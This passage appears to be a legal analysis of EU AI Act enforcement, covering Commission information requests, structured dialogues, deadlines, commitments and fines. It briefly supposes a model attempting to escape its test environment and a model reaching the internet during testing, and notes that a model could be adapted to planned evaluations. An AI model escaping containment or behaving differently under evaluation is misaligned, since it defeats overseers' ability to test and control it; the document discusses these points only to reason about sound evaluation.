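An evaluation transcript records what testers entered and how the model responded. The Commission might request all 100,000 transcripts from a provider's cybersecurity tests to check whether the evaluation met the standard in Article 55. The provider's best objection is that Annex XI requires results, and the Code requires only samples unless the AI Office asks for more. The Commission would in effect be conducting its own evaluation without following Article 92 if it read every transcript.

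The Commission would probably reply that it is reading existing records, not operating the model, and that it cannot tell from a score whether the provider marked the answers correctly. This reply is persuasive on the type of information requested, but less so on the quantity. If 1% of the transcripts contain a scoring error, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Requesting every transcript would then be difficult to justify as a first step.

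A small sample is less useful if the Commission is looking for rare behaviour. If the model attempted to escape its test environment in one out of every 10,000 transcripts, a sample of 300 would miss this about 97% of the time, and a request for the full set would be much easier to defend. The Commission should specify how the provider must draw any sample, for the same reason that Meta's lawyers could not choose which documents were relevant.

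### Internal messages about a release decision

If the Commission requests the messages in which managers discussed whether to release a model, the provider can argue that Article 55 governs how it assessed and mitigated the risks, and that employees may disagree or speak carelessly without breaking any rule. It can add that *Meta* is a poor comparison, because emails can be direct evidence of a plan to exclude competitors but are only indirect evidence of whether a risk assessment was adequate.

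The Commission would probably reply that messages can show whether the company completed its assessment before deciding or wrote it afterwards to support the decision. They may also show that managers knew a safeguard did not work. That knowledge could help establish whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, which matters for a fine.

The request should succeed if it is narrow and has a factual basis. In *Meta*, the Commission could rely on published emails. Here it might have a Model Report that describes the safety team's approval, and a former employee's public statement that the team objected. It could then request messages mentioning the disputed test that the three people who approved the release sent each other in the four weeks before it. A demand for every message about the model would be much harder to justify.

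Such a request can be valid even if it covers private material. In *Meta*, documents that contained sensitive personal data and had no link to the business went into a virtual data room. A few officials examined them there, with Meta's lawyers present, before adding any to the file. Legal privilege is a separate ground for withholding messages.

### Results of abandoned tests

Providers sometimes stop a test halfway or leave it out of their reports. If the Commission asks for the results, a provider's best answer is that it dropped the test because the test was faulty. A broken scoring program can make a harmless model look dangerous, and no rule requires a provider to finish every test it starts.

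The Commission cannot tell a faulty test from one with an unwelcome result without seeing what happened. Selective reporting can also make weak evidence look strong. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a company that runs ten independent versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false pass (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40), and a reader who sees only that pass would be misled.

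This is probably the easiest of the four demands for the Commission to justify, because the results bear directly on whether the provider evaluated its model properly. The provider can protect itself by sending the results with its reasons for stopping the test. If it stopped before there were any results, it can say so, and the Commission cannot use Article 91 to make it finish the test. Tests on an unreleased model also raise a dispute about when the provider's duties begin.

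### A model sold only outside the EU

Suppose a company sells one model in the EU and another only in the United States, and the Commission asks how it tested the American one. The company can object that the Act imposes no duties on a model it has not placed on the EU market, so there is no compliance to assess. *HeidelbergCement* gives this objection some support, although the Court treated the questions about additional countries as a sign of an unclear purpose and did not rule that such questions are always unlawful.

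The Commission would need to connect the question to the EU market. It could do so if the company had built the European model from the American one, or had relied on the American model's test results to justify releasing the European one. It may also check whether the American model is absent from the EU. An app available in Europe might run on the American model, or the company might use the model internally in a way that affects people there, and either could count as placing it on the market. If the company shows that none of this applies and the two models have nothing relevant in common, its objection should succeed.

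## The structured dialogue before a request

Article 91(2) lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission sends it a request for information. The Office can use the dialogue to find out what records the provider has, which would make many disputes over whether information is necessary easier to settle. Article 92(7) provides for a similar dialogue before the Commission requests access to a model, and Article 93(2) provides for one before it requests measures such as a recall. In all three cases, the AI Office opens the dialogue with a single provider. The Act does not define "structured dialogue" or specify how long one should last, who should attend or whether anyone must keep a record.

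### What each dialogue is for

Article 91(2) does not state the purpose of the structured dialogue, but its place before the request suggests that it should help to prepare the request. Suppose the AI Office reads in a Model Report that a model failed most of its cyberattack tests, and wants to know how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. In an hour-long meeting, the company's evaluation team might explain that it has two sets of test logs, one of which covers an outdated version of the model, while the other is small enough to send in full. The Commission could then ask for the right set by name.

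Only Article 92(7) states a purpose for the structured dialogue. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may use the dialogue to learn more about the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other steps to reduce them. If the answers are good enough, the Commission may no longer need access. Otherwise, they can still help it decide what access to request, because its procedural regulation requires the decision to specify the technical means, components and conditions. For example, if the provider explains that a separate filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, evaluators will know that they cannot test that safeguard with the model's weights alone.

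Discussing an evaluation in advance also carries a risk, because a provider that learns the planned tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports the Commission's power to make providers switch off logging during an evaluation for a similar reason, since a provider that could follow the tests might adapt the model to them. The AI Office should therefore ask how the safeguards work without disclosing how the evaluators will try to defeat them.

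A dialogue probably cannot replace the formal request that must come before an evaluation of compliance. Article 91(2) places the dialogue before "the request for information", which suggests that the legislators expected a request to follow. The Commission could still argue that the dialogue is part of Article 91, so unsatisfactory answers in it would be enough to allow an evaluation.

The dialogue under Article 93(2) comes later, when the Commission is already considering a particular measure. The provider may still dispute the facts, but the discussion will probably be mainly about what it should change and how quickly.

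### Commitments that become binding

Under Article 93(3), a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments during this last dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model can break into hospital computer systems with little human help, the provider might offer to restrict that capability to customers whose identity it has checked, and to have an outside laboratory test the restriction every three months. If the Commission considers this sufficient, it can make both commitments binding without requesting measures itself.

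The Commission can make a provider's commitments binding under Article 93(3) only if they reduce a systemic risk at EU level. If a provider left the energy figures out of its technical documentation and promises to add them, the Commission cannot make that promise binding. It would have to request compliance with Article 53 or consider a fine. The same applies to any promise from a provider whose models do not carry systemic risk.

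The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. Article 93(3) does not expressly set this condition for commitments, so the Commission could accept commitments to measures that it could not yet request. A provider might welcome the chance to avoid an evaluation that would expose its weights and source code, but it might also agree to more than the evidence would have justified in order to avoid one.

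The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the Commission closed them on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. If the Commission had not yet opened proceedings when it accepted the commitments, it can open them.

It is less clear whether breaking a commitment is itself a ground for a fine. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure the Commission requested under Article 93, but a commitment comes from the provider. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the offer into an obligation of the same kind. The provider could reply that a fine needs a clearer legal basis. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that breaking the commitment also left the provider in breach of Article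 55.

### An option for the AI Office, not a right of the provider

Under all three articles, the AI Office "may" open a dialogue. A provider therefore has no right to a dialogue before a request, and it could not defeat the request merely by showing that none took place. Elsewhere in the same part of the Act, the legislators used stricter wording for compulsory steps. For example, the AI Office may evaluate a model only "after consulting the Board".

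A provider might instead rely on the guidelines of July 2025, in which the European Commission (2025) promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". EU courts protect expectations that an authority has created through precise and unconditional assurances. But the guidelines mention structured dialogues only as an example of how providers should engage with the AI Office in the later stages of possible formal proceedings. This sets out what the Commission expects of providers and does not commit the Office to inviting them to a dialogue.

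The Act also does not expressly oblige a provider to accept an invitation. Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission when it exercises its powers. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a compromise text from November of that year, already contained this phrase. The Commission could argue that refusing to talk breaches the duty to cooperate. The provider could answer that its attendance is not necessary, since the Commission can put the same questions in a formal request. The provider's argument seems stronger, as long as the provider replies properly to the request that will probably follow.

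### Informal contact and the hearing before a fine

The AI Office had been talking to providers for a year before it could use Article 91. According to its page on the guidelines, the European Commission expected providers to "informally collaborate" with the Office's technical staff from 2 August 2025. In the guidelines, the Commission encourages this contact while a model is still in training and asks providers that foresee difficulties to explain how and when they will comply. The Commission also said that, during the first year, it would treat signatories of the Code that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision in this period as "very cooperative".

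That contact was not a structured dialogue under Articles 91 to 93, which did not yet apply. It can continue alongside the formal powers. The hearing that the Commission must give a provider before fining it is separate from both the contact and the structured dialogue.

| | Informal contact | Structured dialogue | Hearing before a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Either side | The AI Office | The Commission, by sending its preliminary findings |
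| When it takes place | At any time, including during training | Before a request for information, access or measures | After the preliminary findings and before a fine |
| Whether it is compulsory | No | No | The Commission must offer the opportunity |
| What the provider learns about the case | Whatever the AI Office tells it | Whatever the AI Office tells it | The findings and, on request, material from the file |
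| Form | No set form | No set form | Written observations of up to 50 pages, with at least 21 days to submit them |

In a structured dialogue, the provider may have to explain its conduct without knowing what evidence the Commission already has, because it cannot ask to see the file until it receives preliminary findings. It keeps its right to respond to those findings whatever it said in the dialogue, and the Commission cannot treat the dialogue as a substitute for the hearing.

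A provider may not be able to tell whether a call from the AI Office is informal or part of a structured dialogue. The provider should ask which article the Office is relying on, because the answer can have legal consequences.

### The invitation and the file

Under the procedural regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue interrupts the limitation period for a fine, even if the provider declines. The Commission then has a new five years to act, within an overall limit. Uuk welcomed the interruption rules when they were still in draft, partly because they give the Commission time for complex investigations. The rules also mean that a provider gains nothing by prolonging the talks in the hope that the period will expire.

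An informal call might have the same effect, because the regulation covers "any action" the Commission takes to investigate conduct for which it can impose a fine, and invitations are only one of the listed examples. A general conversation about new testing methods would not qualify, but a call about a particular suspected breach could. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the informal contact of the previous year probably could not have had that effect.

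Information that a provider shares in a dialogue may later be disclosed to others. Under Article 9(2) of the procedural regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies information for proceedings that may lead to a fine agrees that the Commission may grant access to it through the case file. For example, if one provider explains in a dialogue how its evaluations work, and the Commission later uses the explanation in a case against a competitor, the competitor's outside lawyers may be able to read it.

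The first provider could object that it did not supply the information for any proceedings, because none existed when it spoke. The rule's wording partly supports this objection, since it refers to information obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the regulation. The Commission could reply that the information serves those purposes once it enters the file. A cautious provider would identify its business secrets when it shares them instead of relying on the objection.

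The provider may have more trouble seeing the Commission's own account of the conversation. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, which could include an official's notes of the meeting. If the provider wants a record that both sides have seen, it can send the AI Office a written summary afterwards and ask for corrections.

### False statements made only in a dialogue

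The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect information in response to a request under Article 91. Whether it can also fine a provider for an incorrect statement made only in a structured dialogue depends on how one reads Article 101(1)(b). For example, a provider's head of security might tell the AI Office during a dialogue that a model never reached the internet in testing, and the company's logs might later show that it did.

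That provision, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, covers a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can argue that the words after "or" create a separate offence that does not depend on a request. It can also point out that Article 99(5), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, punishes false information given to national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify some AI systems) only when it is given "in reply to a request". The legislators left those words out of Article 101. The Commission could add that a dialogue would be little use if a company could lie in it without consequences.

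The provider can reply that both halves of Article 101(1)(b) belong to a single point about requests, so the second half naturally describes a bad answer to a request. Article 91(4) supports this reading because it requires the Commission to warn the provider in the request about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. No article requires such a warning in an invitation to a dialogue. The word "incomplete" also makes most sense when the Commission has specified what it wants, since it is otherwise hard to know what a complete answer would contain. The provider can also argue that courts should not extend a penalty beyond its clear wording.

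The provider's reading seems better for incomplete statements. The arguments are more evenly balanced for the false statement about internet access, because a statement can be false whether or not a formal request prompted it. The Court of Justice would have to settle the point.

The Commission can avoid much of this uncertainty by repeating the important questions in a formal request. The head of security's company would then have to correct the statement or repeat it and risk a fine if it is false. If the company corrected it, the Commission could ask why the first version was wrong. The Commission could also argue that a deliberate lie breaches the duty to cooperate in Article 53(3) and so falls under Article 101(1)(a) instead.

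### When a dialogue is worth having

A short dialogue can save time, which is valuable for an office with few staff. If the Commission misunderstands how a company stores its test results, its request may produce thousands of irrelevant files, and it may then have to send a second request with another deadline. Talking to the company first could prevent this. It could also help the Commission meet the standard in *HeidelbergCement*, because an authority that knows what records exist can explain more precisely why it needs them.

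Dialogue may also build trust. Engineers may be more willing to explain a weakness in a safeguard in a meeting aimed at understanding the problem than in response to formal questions. But this argument has limits, because what they say may end up in the file and the invitation has already given the Commission more time to impose a fine.

The main practical objection is delay. The Act sets no time limit for a dialogue, and the provider can usually keep selling the model while the talks continue. If a dialogue takes six weeks and the request that follows allows four more, the Commission waits ten weeks for its first documents. That is more than a third of the six months a signatory would normally have to update the Model Report for its most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, October 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

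*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in November. In it, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the first information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their computation and test results. This second demand applies strongly to structured dialogue, because the AI Office hears the company's account without necessarily seeing the records behind it, although the letter was not an argument against such dialogue.

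Critics can also object that commitments allow a company to negotiate its obligations in private. In feedback on the draft procedural regulation, Uuk pointed out that the draft had no provisions on publishing evaluation results or reporting on the status of proceedings. Uuk recommended letting civil society organisations, independent researchers and affected companies submit evidence, as interested third parties can in competition cases. The Commission added neither mechanism to the final regulation. A company that builds products on a model and complains about its provider may comment before the Commission closes the resulting proceedings, but nobody outside the dialogue has a corresponding right before the Commission makes commitments binding.

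The public may not learn whether a structured dialogue took place. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't show whether the AI Office held a structured dialogue with either company first.

The informality of the dialogue also makes it harder to hold the Commission to account. In a formal request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, which the provider can then challenge. In a dialogue, officials could ask about sales forecasts or a model sold only in the United States without explaining how the answers relate to the Act, and a company that wants to appear cooperative might answer.

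These objections are weakest when the AI Office does not know what records exist and uses a brief dialogue to find out. They are much stronger when it already knows which document it needs, or when the provider might delete relevant records after learning of the Office's interest. In those cases, the Commission would do better to send the request immediately.

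## Formal requests: deadlines, reasoned requests and penalties

Unlike a structured dialogue, a formal request for information has a set form. Under Article 91(4), the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines in Article 101 for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For example, it could cite Article 91(1), explain that it is assessing whether a provider's tests for cyberattack capabilities were state of the art, ask for the test logs from March to June 2026, allow 20 days, and mention the fines.

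The Commission could struggle to enforce an incomplete or vague request. Without a deadline, it would struggle to prove that an answer was late. If it asked only for "relevant safety records", the provider could argue that nobody could tell what a complete answer would contain. A court could also annul a request that states its purpose vaguely, as in *HeidelbergCement*.

### Who must answer

Article 91(5) requires the provider or its representative to supply the requested information. If the provider is a company, the answer must come from people authorised to represent it by law or under its own statutes, such as its directors. An engineer may write the answer, but someone with that authority must submit it.

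Authorised lawyers may also reply for a provider, but the provider remains "fully responsible" if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Suppose an evaluation team tells the company's outside lawyers that it tested every released version of a model, when it had left out two, and the lawyers repeat this to the Commission. The lawyers may have had no way to check the claim, but the company had the test logs. Article 101 also allows fines only against providers, so the Commission could fine nobody if responsibility passed to the lawyers.

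The rule is harsher when the lawyers make the mistake, such as forgetting an attachment. The Commission would still have to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the provider could argue that it chose competent lawyers and gave them the whole file. "Fully responsible" suggests that this argument would fail, although it might reduce the fine. The simplest precaution is for someone who knows the tests to read the final version before the lawyers send it.

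### How long the provider has

The European Commission sets the deadline for each request, since neither the Act nor the Commission's procedural regulation fixes a number of days. Article 13 of the procedural regulation requires the Commission to consider the facts, the law and everyone's interests, particularly the right to be heard and the need for the investigation to move quickly. A week may be reasonable for the Annex XI technical documentation, which the provider should already have, while test logs held by several outside laboratories might need a month.

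The regulation sets a minimum response time only at a later stage, when a provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports a 14-day minimum in the March draft, so the Commission added a week in the final text but did not add a minimum for information requests.

Under Article 12 of the procedural regulation, time starts running on the working day after the triggering event, here the arrival of the request. The EU's general rules for counting time, set out in the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), also exclude the day of arrival, but they start the period on the next calendar day, even if that is a Saturday. The difference matters when a request arrives on a Friday, as in this example with a 20-day limit.

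| | Under the procedural regulation | Under Regulation 1182/71 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | Friday 8 January 2027 | Friday 8 January 2027 |
| First day of the period | Monday 11 January | Saturday 9 January |
| Twentieth day | Saturday 30 January | Thursday 28 January |
| Deadline | End of Monday 1 February | End of Thursday 28 January |

Both calculations include weekends. Regulation 1182/71 still applies apart from the starting rule. It moves a deadline that falls on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday to the end of the next working day, so the provider has until 1 February. If the Commission had allowed 20 working days instead, weekends would not count and the deadline would be Friday 5 February.

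Only the public holidays of the member state or EU institution where someone has to act count. A deadline that falls on Thanksgiving therefore does not move, even if all the provider's staff are in California.

The starting rule can give providers extra time even in emergencies. If the Commission sends a request on a Friday and allows 48 hours, the period starts on Monday and runs until the end of Tuesday. The Commission can ask for an answer over the weekend, but it probably could not fine the provider for failing to give one.

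Article 12's wording covers time limits under the AI Act generally, although one could question whether it applies to requests under Article 91, as with the rule on live data feeds. A cautious provider could avoid the question by replying by 28 January.

### Delivering the answer

Under Article 14 of the procedural regulation, senders normally submit documents digitally and must sign them with a qualified electronic signature. This is the most secure type of signature in EU law and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signatory's identity. A company outside the EU may not have one, and if it waits until the last day to apply, it risks missing the deadline.

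A digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If the deadline is Monday 1 February and a provider uploads its answer at 23:30 that day, but an official acknowledges it the next morning, the answer is a day late on a literal reading. The provider could reply that it supplied the information within the period, as Article 91 requires, and that it doesn't control when officials send acknowledgements. That seems right, but uploading a few days earlier would be safer.

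A document does not count as received if it is unusable, contains malware, or has a signature that the Commission cannot verify. The Commission must then tell the sender without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, so a corrupted file does not immediately count as a failure to answer. If digital delivery is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the provider may use registered mail, and if that fails too, it may deliver the documents by hand. In both cases, the date of delivery counts.

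The regulation has no matching rule for when a provider receives a request. If a letter reaches a general inbox on a Friday and someone opens it the following Tuesday, the provider and the Commission could disagree about when the response period began. In the example above, the deadline would be 1 February whether the request arrived on 8, 11 or 12 January. The Commission can avoid the problem by stating the deadline as a calendar date in the request.

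### Requests that must give reasons

The rules on general-purpose models use "reasoned request" and similar terms for requests by different parties. The AI Office can make such a request to a provider's authorised representative, the scientific panel can make one to the Commission, and a provider can make one for more time.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must authorise its representative to give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information and documentation needed to show that the provider complies with its duties under Chapter V. Such a request can be a quick way to get the Annex XI file, because the representative must keep a copy. Prighter, a company that acts as a representative for such providers, lists handling documentation requests among a representative's tasks.

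If the representative refuses a request under Article 54, the AI Office has less power to enforce it, because Article 101(1)(b) covers failure to comply with requests under Article 91 only. The Commission could argue that the provider breached Article 54 if the provider had not given the representative the necessary authority or documents. Sending a new request under Article 91, which the representative may also answer, would usually be simpler.

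The scientific panel must go through the Commission to question a provider, and Article 91(3) requires it to substantiate its request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a particular task, makes the request with the authorisation of at least a third of the members. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission, so at least 20 must agree. This threshold is lower than the simple majority of 31 that the panel needs to issue an alert about a systemic risk.

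The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from carrying out its task, and that the amount, scope, detail and type of information requested do not exceed what the task requires. For example, a rapporteur studying how well companies test for biological risks might need the test scores and scoring rules for four models, but would struggle to justify requesting all of the models' training data. The AI Office must also consider the provider's trade secrets.

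The AI Office has two weeks to process the panel's request. It can ask for further justification, in which case the two weeks start only once the rapporteur has supplied it. If the Office refuses the request, it must tell the panel why. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it receives and how it handled them. Even if the Office finds a request necessary and proportionate, the regulation provides only that it "may" prepare a request to the provider. The Commission also appoints the rapporteurs, in consultation with the panel's chair, so the panel depends on the Commission both to begin this procedure and to complete it.

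Article 91(3) appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the panel's tasks under Article 68(2), which deals with the selection of experts, but the tasks are in Article 68(3). The 2025 regulation uses the correct reference, and a provider is very unlikely to escape a request because of the mistake.

A provider that needs more time must send the Commission a reasoned request before the deadline expires. Under Article 13(2) of the procedural regulation, the Commission considers whether the provider has substantiated its request and whether the delay could harm the investigation. A general claim of being busy is unlikely to be enough. The provider would have a stronger case if, for example, it supplied half of the test logs on time and explained that an outside laboratory holds the rest and has promised to send them by 5 February.

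The regulation does not provide that asking for an extension suspends the deadline, so a provider that asks on the last afternoon may miss it before getting a reply. Providers should also ask for a specific date, because "ten more days" is ambiguous. In the earlier example, extending the period from 20 to 30 days would move the deadline to Tuesday 9 February, but counting ten days from the original deadline would move it to Thursday 11 February.

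### Can the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a "simple request"?

Mätzler described the first letters under Article 91, titled "Simple request for information", as "not as simple as the title may suggest". The title is also legally puzzling. In competition law and under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can choose between a simple request and a formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a false answer. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the Commission can also fine it for not answering. The decision must also mention the company's right to challenge it in court.

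Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Its list of what a request must contain closely resembles the Digital Services Act's list for simple requests. Both include a warning about fines for false answers but not for failing to answer. Yet Article 91(5) requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101(1)(b), in the European Commission's online text, allows a fine if the provider "failed to comply with a request". The legislators seem to have combined the form of a simple request with the consequences of a decision.

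If a provider missed the deadline to reply to its first letter with this title, its best argument would be that a company should be able to tell from a letter what penalty it risks. The title and the warning both match a type of request that a company may ignore elsewhere in EU law. The provider could also cite Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported in August 2026 that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply.

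The Commission could answer that no article requires a second request, and that the same news report describes companies as legally obliged to provide what the Commission formally requests. The title officials give the letter cannot remove a duty that Parliament and the Council created. Article 91(4) sets out what the letter must contain, but it does not limit the conduct punishable under Article 101.

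The Commission's position is stronger. It can fine a provider that doesn't answer a first letter, as long as the letter was a request under Article 91 and not an informal questionnaire. Euractiv's two steps better describe how the Commission is likely to proceed than what the law requires.

The Commission would also have to show that the provider was at least negligent. A company that read the letter and chose not to reply could hardly deny negligence, even if its lawyers had told it that answering was voluntary. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has refused to excuse companies that relied on wrong legal advice. The provider would have a much stronger defence if the letter, or the official who sent it, had clearly assured it that it could decline to answer. The Commission should therefore send a second letter that expressly mentions fines for not replying, even if this takes a few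 more weeks.

The 2025 regulation on the scientific panel refers to a "decision for the Commission to issue a request" under Article 91. This probably means the Commission's internal decision to send a request, although it could mean that the request is itself a formal decision. The regulation's introduction supports the first reading because it mentions only a request that the AI Office prepares and the Commission issues. Either way, the phrase covers only requests that begin with the panel.

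If a provider can be fined for not answering a request, it should be able to challenge the request in court. The EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, and a company normally has two months to bring a case. The Commission might argue that a letter titled "simple request" is only a preparatory step, and that the provider can raise its objections if a fine follows. The provider would then have to risk a fine before a court could consider whether the Commission was entitled to the information. The Commission would also find it hard to reconcile this argument with treating the letter as binding.

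A provider that considers a request unlawful can reduce its risk by answering under protest while challenging the request in court. The challenge does not suspend the deadline unless the court orders it. The Commission may have had the information for years by the time the court rules, but a successful challenge could prevent it from using the answer as evidence.

### How large the fine can be

Fines are capped at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €400 million, 3% would be €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 3.75% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the provider, the larger the share of its turnover that €15 million represents.

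The maximum fine is the same for a misleading answer as for a failure to assess a model's risks. Competition law, by contrast, caps fines at 1% of turnover for false information and 10% for a cartel. Article 101 leaves it to the Commission to reflect the difference between infringements in the amount of the fine. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate as well as dissuasive. An employee's mistake in a table, corrected by the company the next day, should lead to a much smaller fine than a year of deliberately not answering.

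The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission impose only fines, whereas in competition law it can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to answer a formal decision. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, that would be up to about €6.8 million a day. Article 101 does mention periodic penalty payments when it describes how to fix the amount, and the procedural regulation mentions them in its rules on limitation periods, but these references are probably left over from the laws that served as models.

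The difference between a daily penalty and a fine matters if a provider would rather pay than disclose. A daily penalty grows until the provider complies, whereas a fine punishes past conduct. The Commission can impose a larger fine for a long delay, or send another request and fine the provider again if it ignores that one too. It can also evaluate the model under Article 92, which a provider with something to hide may fear more than a fine.

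### What misleading answers have cost in merger cases

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101. Its merger reviews offer some precedents, because merging companies must also give it correct information about matters it cannot easily check.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook employees had known this, and it fined the company €110 million. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, explained that the Commission must decide on mergers "in full knowledge of accurate facts" (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading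 information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

The fine was unusually large. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), the Commission had rarely used this power since 1990, and its largest previous fine was €50,000. That was also the legal maximum until 2004, when the limit rose to 1% of a company's worldwide turnover. Facebook was the first company fined under the new limit. Agence Europe reported that the fine could have been about twice as large, but the Commission reduced it because the company had cooperated. If 1% of Facebook's turnover was about €220 million, the 3% limit in Article 101 would have been about €660 million.

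The Commission left its merger approval in place despite the false information because it had also relied on other factors. The European consumer organisation BEUC regretted that decision. A provider could likewise face a fine for misdescribing a safety test even if its model later proved safe. But such a fine has limits. Facebook kept WhatsApp, and a provider that misled the Commission about a model might have sold it for years before the Commission found out.

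Later merger fines were smaller. The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 for giving incorrect information about its plans for a large offshore wind turbine, and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021 for concealing a research project. It fined all three companies for the content of their answers rather than for failing to answer.

The case of the online retailer Temu is closer to a failure to reply. The Commission inspected its premises in Ireland in December 2025 under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers companies that receive money from governments outside the EU. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents about its management, IT systems and business records. A refusal during an inspection is easier to prove than an incomplete reply by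 letter, but the case suggests that the Commission is willing to pursue a company for withholding information.

### How long the Commission has to impose a fine

Under Article 10 of the procedural regulation, the Commission normally has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or the provider repeats it, the five years start when it ends.

A request for information restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, as does an invitation to a structured dialogue. If a provider gives a false answer on 1 February 2027, the Commission has until early February 2032 to fine it. If the Commission sends a follow-up request about that answer in June 2030, it has until June 2035. Another request in 2034 would extend the deadline only to February 2037, because the Commission must impose the fine within ten years of the original conduct. Neither limit runs while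 the EU courts are reviewing a Commission decision.

The restart applies to the conduct the Commission is investigating. A request about a model's cybersecurity tests would probably not restart the period for a missing copyright policy. A very broad request might cover both, which gives the Commission a reason to write one, but the request's purpose could then be too vague.

It is less clear when the period starts for an unanswered request. The Commission could argue that the failure continues for as long as it lacks the information, while the provider could argue that it broke the rule once, on the day the deadline passed. The Commission's view seems more natural, since the provider can end the failure at any time by answering. False answers are a harder case, because the provider makes the statement on a particular day but the Commission may rely on it for years. A provider that discovers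 a mistake has good reason to correct it promptly, since doing so would end any continuing infringement and could reduce the fine.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart this period, and it pauses while the provider has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement.

### Opening and reopening proceedings

The Commission can request information from a provider without opening proceedings, the formal stage that may end in a fine. In December 2026, Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. At the time, it was still assessing both companies' replies to its requests.

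The Commission can open proceedings over how a provider handled a request without alleging that the model itself breaks any rule. Such a case could be short. If the provider did not answer, the Commission needs little more than the request, proof that it arrived, and confirmation that no answer came by the deadline. Proving that an answer was misleading requires a reliable account of the facts from another source, such as an evaluation, a former employee or the provider's later statements.

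After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the response before it can find that the provider broke the law. It must allow at least 21 days for the response, so a provider that receives the findings on Monday 1 March 2027 has until at least Monday 22 March. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The response must also be correct, complete and not misleading, so a provider accused of giving a false answer has to be particularly careful in its defence.

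If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. This gives the provider some certainty, but the Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information. A provider that avoids a fine by giving a false answer may therefore face the original allegation again, as well as a fine for the answer. The Commission can also reopen a case if the measures it requested prove ineffective. The regulation's list of grounds for reopening a case begins with "including", so others are possible.

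The regulation sets no separate time limit for reopening a case. The Commission must still observe the limitation period for the conduct, and reopening does not restart the ten-year limit. If it closes a case about a false answer from February 2027 and discovers the deception in 2036, it would have only until February 2037, plus any time the matter spent in court, to impose a fine. It would also need to have taken steps to keep the five-year period from expiring before then.

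## What a provider may withhold and who may see its answers

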